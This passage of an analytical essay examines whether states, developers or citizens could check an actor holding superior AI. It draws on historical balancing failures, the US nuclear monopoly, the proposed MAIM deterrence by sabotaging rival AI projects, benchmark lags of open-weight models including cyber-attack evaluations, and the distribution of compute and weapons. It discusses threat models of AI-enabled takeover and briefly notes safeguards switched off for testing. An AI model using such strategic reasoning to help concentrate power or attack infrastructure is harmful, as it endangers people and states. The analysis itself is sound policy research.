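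These cases don't show how often balancing succeeds, because the researchers were looking for exceptions to a supposedly universal rule. A defender of Waltz could cite the coalition of Babylonians and Medes that destroyed Assyria's capital in 612 BCE, but Assyria had by then dominated the region for more than a century. Balancing that slow would do little to help people living under an AI-backed empire. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post by a reviewer of four books on the subject, concludes that the strong version of the theory fails but a weaker one might survive.

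According to Kaufman and colleagues, a leading state was more likely to dominate when it could administer what it conquered, so that each conquest made it stronger, and when no new great power could arrive from outside. Europe's would-be conquerors repeatedly faced outside powers such as Russia and, later, the United States. Today's state system covers the whole world, so no outside powers remain. Obedient AI could also make conquered territory easier to administer.

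### Why alliances failed or came too late

China's Warring States period shows several ways that balancing can go wrong. In *Balancing in Ancient China*, Qi Haixia asks why the Chinese states balanced successfully against the kingdoms of Wei and Qi but failed against Qin.

One problem was *buck-passing*, which means leaving another state to oppose the leader. It is a form of free-riding, made more attractive because the leader and its opponent may exhaust each other. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. Qi, the furthest away, stayed out of the fighting and surrendered almost without resistance once it was alone. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would do most of the fighting against Germany.

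Some states join the stronger side, which political scientists call *bandwagoning*. They may hope for a share of the gains or want to be spared. Qin bribed ministers in rival kingdoms to keep those kingdoms from helping one another, and Prussia and Austria sent troops to support Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than against power itself. This helps explain why Western European countries allied with the United States after 1945, even though it was the strongest state in the world. A leading AI power that seemed friendly might therefore meet little resistance while it pulled ahead, and its intentions could change afterwards.

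States also balanced against the wrong rival. In 284 BCE, a coalition that included Qin devastated the kingdom of Qi, one of the few states that could have resisted Qin later. Qin had spent decades strengthening its army and bureaucracy through internal reforms, which alarm rivals less than conquests do. A growing lead in AI would be at least as hard to see, because most of the progress would happen inside data centres.

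Qin's rivals could have copied its reforms, but Wohlforth and colleagues find that states often failed to copy a leader's innovations, partly because established elites stood to lose from them. AI is easier to copy than a system of government because a country can download an open-weight model without taking land from its nobles. Resistance from elites may therefore matter less with AI, at least for countries with enough computing power.

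### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a much clearer technological lead than Qin ever had. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, its monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted from the first American test, on 16 July 1945, until the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. In practice, the lead was smaller than those dates suggest. By a commonly cited count, the United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In early 1947, none of its bombs was fully assembled, and assembling one took a team of 39 people about two days. Norris, Cochran and Arkin note that the first mass-produced bomb went into production only in March 1949.

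Delivering the bombs was also difficult. In 1948, the air force had only about thirty aircraft modified to carry them, and these needed foreign bases to reach most Soviet targets. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, no crew completed the mission as planned. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, calls the monopoly largely a "paper tiger".

Very few people knew this at the time. Senator Brien McMahon had written the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control and had just become chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee. Yet he said in January 1949 that he didn't know how many bombs the country had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

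Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear lead before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. The historian Gentile describes how the idea of preventive war spread among military planners, but says the planners were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

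The US government tried negotiation instead. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Each proposal would have left the other side vulnerable during the transition, and the two sides never reached an agreement.

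Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were working on their own bomb, with help from spies inside the American project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It would probably have succeeded without the spies, because it had capable physicists and a ruler willing to spend almost anything.

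### Why the monopoly didn't become permanent

Historians still disagree about why the United States didn't turn its nuclear lead into lasting dominance. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the main theories nor the main histories fully explain what American leaders chose to do with nuclear weapons. The explanations overlap, and with only one case it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

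The simplest explanation is that the United States was too weak to win. That fits 1946 very well but later years less well. By mid-1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, yet it still didn't attack. A state leading in AI might get past the weak stage much faster. Copying a trained model takes hours, so a leader with enough chips could go from a few copies to millions much faster than a state could produce plutonium for bombs. It would still have to build any drones or missiles that the AI designed, though automated factories could speed this up too.

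Winning would also have taken an enormous military effort. An American military committee estimated in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by themselves force a surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Occupying the Soviet Union would then have taken millions of soldiers, and American troops had protested in early 1946 because the army wasn't sending them home fast enough. If machines could fight, police and administer an occupied country, the leader in AI would need far fewer willing people. This is probably the largest difference between the two cases.

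Reluctance at home to strike first might survive better. President Harry Truman's government rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the air force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites. An elected leader with superior AI might be just as reluctant. But a country that pulled ahead through economic growth or deniable cyberattacks might never have to order an obvious first strike. Its legislature might also know as little about the size of the lead as McMahon did.

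Americans also misjudged how much time they had. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. A government that expects its monopoly to last has little reason to start a terrible war to protect it. AI companies and governments usually talk about leads of months, so an ambitious leader might feel more pressure to act quickly.

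Theft would probably be an even bigger problem for an AI leader than it was for the United States. Fuchs could only give away designs, which the Soviet Union still had to turn into reactors, plutonium and a working bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though better AI could change the balance between hackers and defenders (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). Delaney also points out that a thief with fewer chips could still fall behind, even with an equally good model (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*).

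The main rivals of an AI leader would already have nuclear weapons, which no rival of the United States had before 1949. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would have trouble disabling all of these weapons. A rival can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and physical sabotage of the missiles might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. The threat of retaliation would deter an invasion, but it would not necessarily prevent a gradual loss of economic and political independence. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons of their own.

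### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states could stop a front-runner before its lead becomes decisive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would watch its rivals' AI projects, and if one seemed about to produce AI that would let its owner dominate everyone, the others would sabotage it. They might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The expectation of sabotage should deter every government from trying to build such a system alone.

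The threat of attack could make both parity and joint action less important. A country with mediocre AI but good hackers or missiles could stop a much stronger project without first negotiating an alliance. Buck-passing could still be a problem, because each power would prefer that another attack the data centre and risk the retaliation.

Several critics doubt that governments would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries about both false alarms and missed threats. American officials might attack by mistake after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, or they might overlook a new algorithm that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised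 them in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost relatively little to develop.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. They suggest fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross, and expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

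Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from continuing its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may prefer to continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the project would be expensive and slow it down, and that a state which ignored repeated warnings would have to expect something worse than sabotage. The proposal therefore relies partly on the fear of a wider war. A government might not dare to carry out the threat, since the victim could treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

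Better security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learn to protect their projects against hackers and spies, missile strikes will be the only way left to stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to keep their projects visible and vulnerable for this reason. That would be hard for a country that also worries about theft to accept, and states would have to settle who exposes themselves first, the same question the Baruch Plan failed over.

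Delaney estimated a roughly 25% chance that the proposal would work, assuming that the United States leads and China is the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but the odds do fall quickly when deterrence depends on several uncertain steps. A 25% chance would still matter a great deal if the alternative were permanent dominance, though the other 75% includes some outcomes that involve war.

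Other researchers would rather make it safer to fall behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes similar resilience along with mutual restraint. If many countries did this, a follower could stay independent without matching the leader in everything, as long as its defences could survive whatever the leader invented next.

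## Measurements of the leading developers' advantage

During the nuclear monopoly, even senior American politicians didn't know how large their country's lead was. The lead in AI is easier to estimate, at least for models that companies have released, because researchers can give them all the same tests. These tests measure the gap in quality between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which matters to states and citizens without a frontier model of their own. They also measure the gap between the top developers, which matters if those developers are supposed to check one another.

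In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that open weights counter the concentration of AI capability in a few well-resourced firms. The Chinese developer Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in this claim. The claim depends on open-weight models staying close in capability to the best closed ones.

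### How researchers calculate a lag

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks and gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag on a given day by taking the best one available and finding the last date on which the best model in the world was no better.

For example, Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the closed frontier at release. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap between the best open and closed models from about 6 points to about 8. The lag in months hardly changed, because Kimi K2.6 still matched the same older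 models.

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the daily average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points. The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The gap in points also implies a longer lag. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months.

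The measured lag also depends on the day chosen, because an open-weight model's lag is smallest at release and grows until a better one replaces it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured lags only on release days, using a different index, and put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 just 3.4 months behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open-weight and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months in that fit, so they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight one can do roughly 7-hour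 tasks at the same rate.

Mozilla promotes open-source software and describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. Its fit also has open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but a small error in either doubling time could move that date by years.

### Lags in hacking ability

Cyberattacks are one way a controller might disable rivals, so the gap in hacking ability may matter more than the average gap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's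 network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

However, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match them. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, didn't match them when AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested the models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code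 in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

In August, Z.ai said its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had run the test itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch's cyber index, published in October, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch's estimate deserves more weight because it draws on several tests and Epoch has no model to sell.

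| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Task length | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 | A range of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

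It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that estimated it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch put the average at three months, but it used a different method. The rise from three months to four is also so small that it may only reflect when a few companies released their models. Mozilla found a gap of only 5 points on Epoch's index on 1 September 2026, but a single new closed model could widen it.

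### What the lag means for different holders

It isn't obvious how much an 8-point advantage is worth. It is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Cunningham and colleagues used survey figures that imply 8 points would roughly double engineers' productivity, but they think those figures are too high. On this evidence, a state using the best open-weight model would have worse AI than a leading developer, but would not be hopelessly behind.

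Citizens are further behind because few of them can run the best open-weight models. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the best that runs on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within about a year. If capability doubles every four months, a one-year lag means an eightfold disadvantage.

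Followers can make up for some of this advantage by running more copies. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the same money would buy about 70 attempts with the cheaper model. Extra attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, but they are much less useful when it can't do a necessary step at all. That inability may be why Kimi K3 never took full control of its targets.

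A comparison of models can also mislead readers about what the people using them can do. For the tests of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models, which customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits. An ordinary user who wants help with hacking might therefore get more from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. The American developers can switch off their models' safeguards, so their advantage over their customers is larger than the public versions of the models would suggest.

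### How often the lead changes hands

The top developers are much closer to one another. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then passed through 17 models by June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for the change: GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and competition has since become fiercer.

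These figures overstate how often one company overtakes another, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, o1, for another 98, so OpenAI stayed in first place for more than six months. Epoch's scores imply that OpenAI also held first place between April and November 2025, with four models in a row. Epoch also counts any improvement, however small. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in first place by scoring 150.5 to its 150.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

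Even so, both of OpenAI's runs ended when Google released a better model. Companies outside the top few haven't fallen far behind either. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 155.1, a level Anthropic had passed only two months earlier. This is fairly good evidence that several developers had access to similar ideas and could act on them quickly, as the developers' version of the argument requires.

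But people still did most of the research during these years, so the record can't show whether a leader could get far ahead once its AI does most of the research. The index also doesn't measure how much AI labour each developer has. A developer could lose first place for seven weeks and still have far more AI labour than the company that overtook it.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Epoch says its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. AISI, by contrast, thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it didn't spend time finding the best way to use each one.

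The other reason is that closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI gives a model a score on the index only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and outsiders can't test unreleased models. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score.

The gap would be larger still if developers used their models internally for months before release, as Forethought warns they might. If a developer uses each model for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models are four months behind the released ones, anyone relying on open weights is seven months behind the model the developer is using. If capability doubles every four months, the developer's model is then 3.4 times as capable as theirs, while a comparison with its latest released model would give a ratio of 2. Competing developers have unreleased models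 too, so internal use affects the gap between them less, unless one holds its models back for much longer than the rest.

A developer can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

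The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Both companies also have reasons to impress investors. Even if Anthropic's 26% is accurate, it is a share of the work and doesn't show how much faster research is going. If that share took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. How quickly the share rose matters more for parity. If it keeps rising, the most important part of a developer's lead could grow for months before any public benchmark shows it.

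### Distillation and the dispute over it

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower needs only an account with the stronger model's provider, and it avoids much of the trial and error that went into building that model. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

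The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing ones. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. If Moonshot trained it on answers from American models that refuse to write exploits, it would have had few good examples to copy. But *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that Z.ai's progress was "really not a distillation story". The article placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model near the frontier in coding, although the model has about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3.

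It remains unclear whether followers stay close to the leaders because they do good research or because they train on answers bought from the leaders' models. Training data could help settle the question, but developers rarely publish it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

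### Whether dependent followers could balance a leader

A follower that only imitates always stays behind, because it has to wait until the leader offers a model, then collect that model's answers and train on them. It can do better if it learns from several competing models and adds its own research. The frequent changes in which developer leads help followers, because if one developer stops selling access, they can still learn from another whose model is nearly as good.

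Followers would be in much more trouble if a single developer pulled far ahead and then cut off their access to its models. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months and the followers are four months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. If the followers depended on the leader completely, they would keep their existing models but stop improving, and a year later the leader would be 16 times as capable as they are. If their own research could double their capability every eight months, the leader would be less than 6 times as capable after that year. A state that wants to remain a check on the leader therefore has good reason to fund its own research, even while distillation is cheaper.

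Cutting off customers would cost the leader revenue and might alert other governments to its plans. But the leader could avoid most of this by continuing to sell an older model while keeping the best one for itself. Followers might go on matching the public model and believe they were keeping up.

Several weaker followers could still combine against the leader, but if they had all trained on its outputs, they might have inherited the same flaws.

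## Measurements of who holds computing power and physical force

If the leader has a thousand times as many chips as a follower, it can run about a thousand times as many copies of a model, even if the follower's model is just as good. The extra copies don't always help much. For example, a thousand copies wouldn't write one speech much better than ten would. But they do help with work that divides easily into separate tasks, such as watching a million cameras or searching ten thousand programs for flaws. A lot of the work for which rulers now need officials and police also divides this way.

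### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot stored most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in about half a byte each, so the files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to a hardware guide by Featherless AI, which hosts open-weight models. The model uses only 104 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the computer has to keep all the parameters available for the next token, which may need different ones.

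Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3 would take 49 of them. AMD ran the model on one server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Such servers cost several hundred thousand dollars. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard of comparison, has 80 gigabytes. The parameters alone would fill 20 H100s, and the model also needs working memory. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 chips. Hobbyists can compress the model further or run it from slower memory, but they lose quality or speed.

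### Copies per holder

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Each of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The table assumes that one copy of Kimi K3 needs 24 H100-equivalents.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Household with one RTX 5090 | About 0.4 | 0 |
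| University with 300 H100s, the number Princeton bought in 2024 | 300 | 12 |
| Mid-sized state using only a public supercomputer like Britain's Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | About 230 |
| Mid-sized state using 1% of the world's AI compute | 171,000 | About 7,100 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | About 73,000 |

The last row uses the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The 1% comes from the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One copy can serve many users at once, so these numbers understate what every holder with at least one copy can do, but the ratios between those holders stay about the same.

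The two rows for a mid-sized state differ by a factor of about 30. A government that relied on its own supercomputer would have one copy for every 320 of OpenAI's. If it could take over private data centres on its territory, it might have one for every ten. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in a crisis it could redirect that half to its own use.

A household can't run Kimi K3, but households together have a lot of computing power. A little over four million RTX 5090s would match OpenAI's total, and gamers own tens of millions of graphics cards, though most are weaker than the 5090. Home internet connections are too slow to combine these cards into one machine, so each would have to run its own small model. The programmer Simon Willison has run one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. It has about a hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters. Citizens might therefore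 come close to a developer's total computing power, but only if millions of them took part, and their models would be about a year behind the frontier.

### Companies that use compute and companies that own it

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100 chips, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 615,000. Together with OpenAI, they used a little over a third of the world's AI compute, which is consistent with Epoch AI's separate conclusion that most of it probably doesn't go to frontier developers. OpenAI had the largest share of the five developers' total, at 28%, but Google DeepMind and any one of the other three together had more than OpenAI. On these figures, the leading developers had similar enough amounts of computing power to check one another.

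Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of the compute sold since 2022, and most of that is chips it designed itself. A quarter of 17.1 million is about 4.3 million, so if Google took its chips back from its cloud customers and its advertising business, Google DeepMind could have about two and a half times what OpenAI used.

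Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, and Google and SpaceXAI develop competing frontier models. Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre that was once the largest in the world, now serves Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Contracts give Anthropic some protection. A provider that broke them would lose revenue and alarm its other customers, but a company trying to take over a country might accept those losses.

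The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips, enough to run some 46,000 copies of Kimi K3. Putting so much compute on one site makes it easier to train large models, but also makes the compute easier for a government to seize or an enemy to bomb.

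### Countries and chipmakers

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is far larger than the country's quarter of world economic output. If the United States acted as one and the rest of the world pooled its 28%, the contest function with *m* = 2 would give the United States an 87% chance of winning. But American compute belongs to companies that compete with one another, and other countries could also use nuclear weapons or sanctions.

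China's total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI compute. Chinese chips are still a weak substitute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because China can't buy or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

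Most other countries are much further behind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI runs on. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031. Gomes points out that countries that get cheaper AI from foreign providers will still be dependent, because they will only have swapped a shortage of hardware for reliance on those providers' platforms.

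The leading countries depend on others too. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Someone seeking control who could direct these suppliers might stop rivals from getting more chips, but this would not affect the chips the rivals already had. The suppliers are also in several countries, so directing them would require foreign governments to cooperate or be too weak to refuse.

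### The source of the 88% figure

Companies that use AI mostly rent it from a few providers. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight model developer Reflection, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of hosted models in their products and operations. His figure comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, whose *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) puts Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%.

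In November 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies that already used AI. They reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted their answers by how much each company used AI and compared the results with public financial figures. The 88% is therefore an estimate of spending, not a count of requests, and it excludes consumers and other countries. Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

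Other investors and vendors get very different results for individual companies. In a survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, OpenAI had about 56% of enterprise spending. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, found that Anthropic had only 7.3% of the use on Langfuse's platform and that smaller providers were gaining. The leader is unclear, but Menlo and a16z agree that a few companies receive most of the money.

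Menlo estimates that the same three providers had a combined share of 69% in 2023, so their total rose even while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. A customer that loses one provider can usually move to another. If all three cut it off, perhaps because a government ordered them to, it would need an open-weight model and somewhere to run it. Tully and colleagues found that open models had 11% of the enterprise market, down from 19% a year earlier, so few companies had much experience with them.

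### Who commands weapons and robots

No AI developer has an army. OpenAI could run 73,000 copies of a model, but only in data centres that the police could enter and shut down. States hold nearly all of the world's heavy weapons, and a few states hold most of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, of which the United States spent 37% and China about 12%.

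Armed forces are now buying AI as well. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department had promised thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 through its Replicator programme but reportedly delivered only hundreds, so a large budget doesn't guarantee a large autonomous force. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, said it built more than 2 million drones in 2024, though human pilots steered most of them.

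A country can lead in computing power without leading in robots or drones. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, and factories in China installed 54% of them. By most estimates, the Chinese company DJI also sells well over half of the world's consumer drones. Someone who controlled the best AI but had few factories might therefore depend on a country with worse AI to make their machines, at least until the AI helped them build more factories.

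Who commands the machines matters as much as how many there are. American policy requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department that wrote the policy can change it. The president commands the armed forces, so in a domestic crisis one side would control the American arsenal unless soldiers refused orders, and autonomous weapons would make their refusal matter less.

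### What citizens with capable AI would still lack

Cheap drones have narrowed the gap in weapons somewhat. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups built drones from commercial and 3D-printed parts and bombed army bases with them. For a while they used drones better than the army did. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, many of them from China, and recovered some of the territory it had lost. AI could help rebels with design and piloting, but they would still need explosives, parts and workshops the army couldn't find.

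In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten military aircraft. Private citizens could have bought similar drones, but the operation took a state agency about 18 months to prepare. AI might do much of the planning for such an attack, so that a few private people could do comparable damage. That would help a resistance movement and a terrorist group equally.

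Running AI on a large scale also requires land and electricity. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a copy of Kimi K3 on 24 H100s uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes. A group that secretly ran a hundred copies would have to hide the power consumption of 2,000 homes, and authorities who discovered the group could cut off its electricity.

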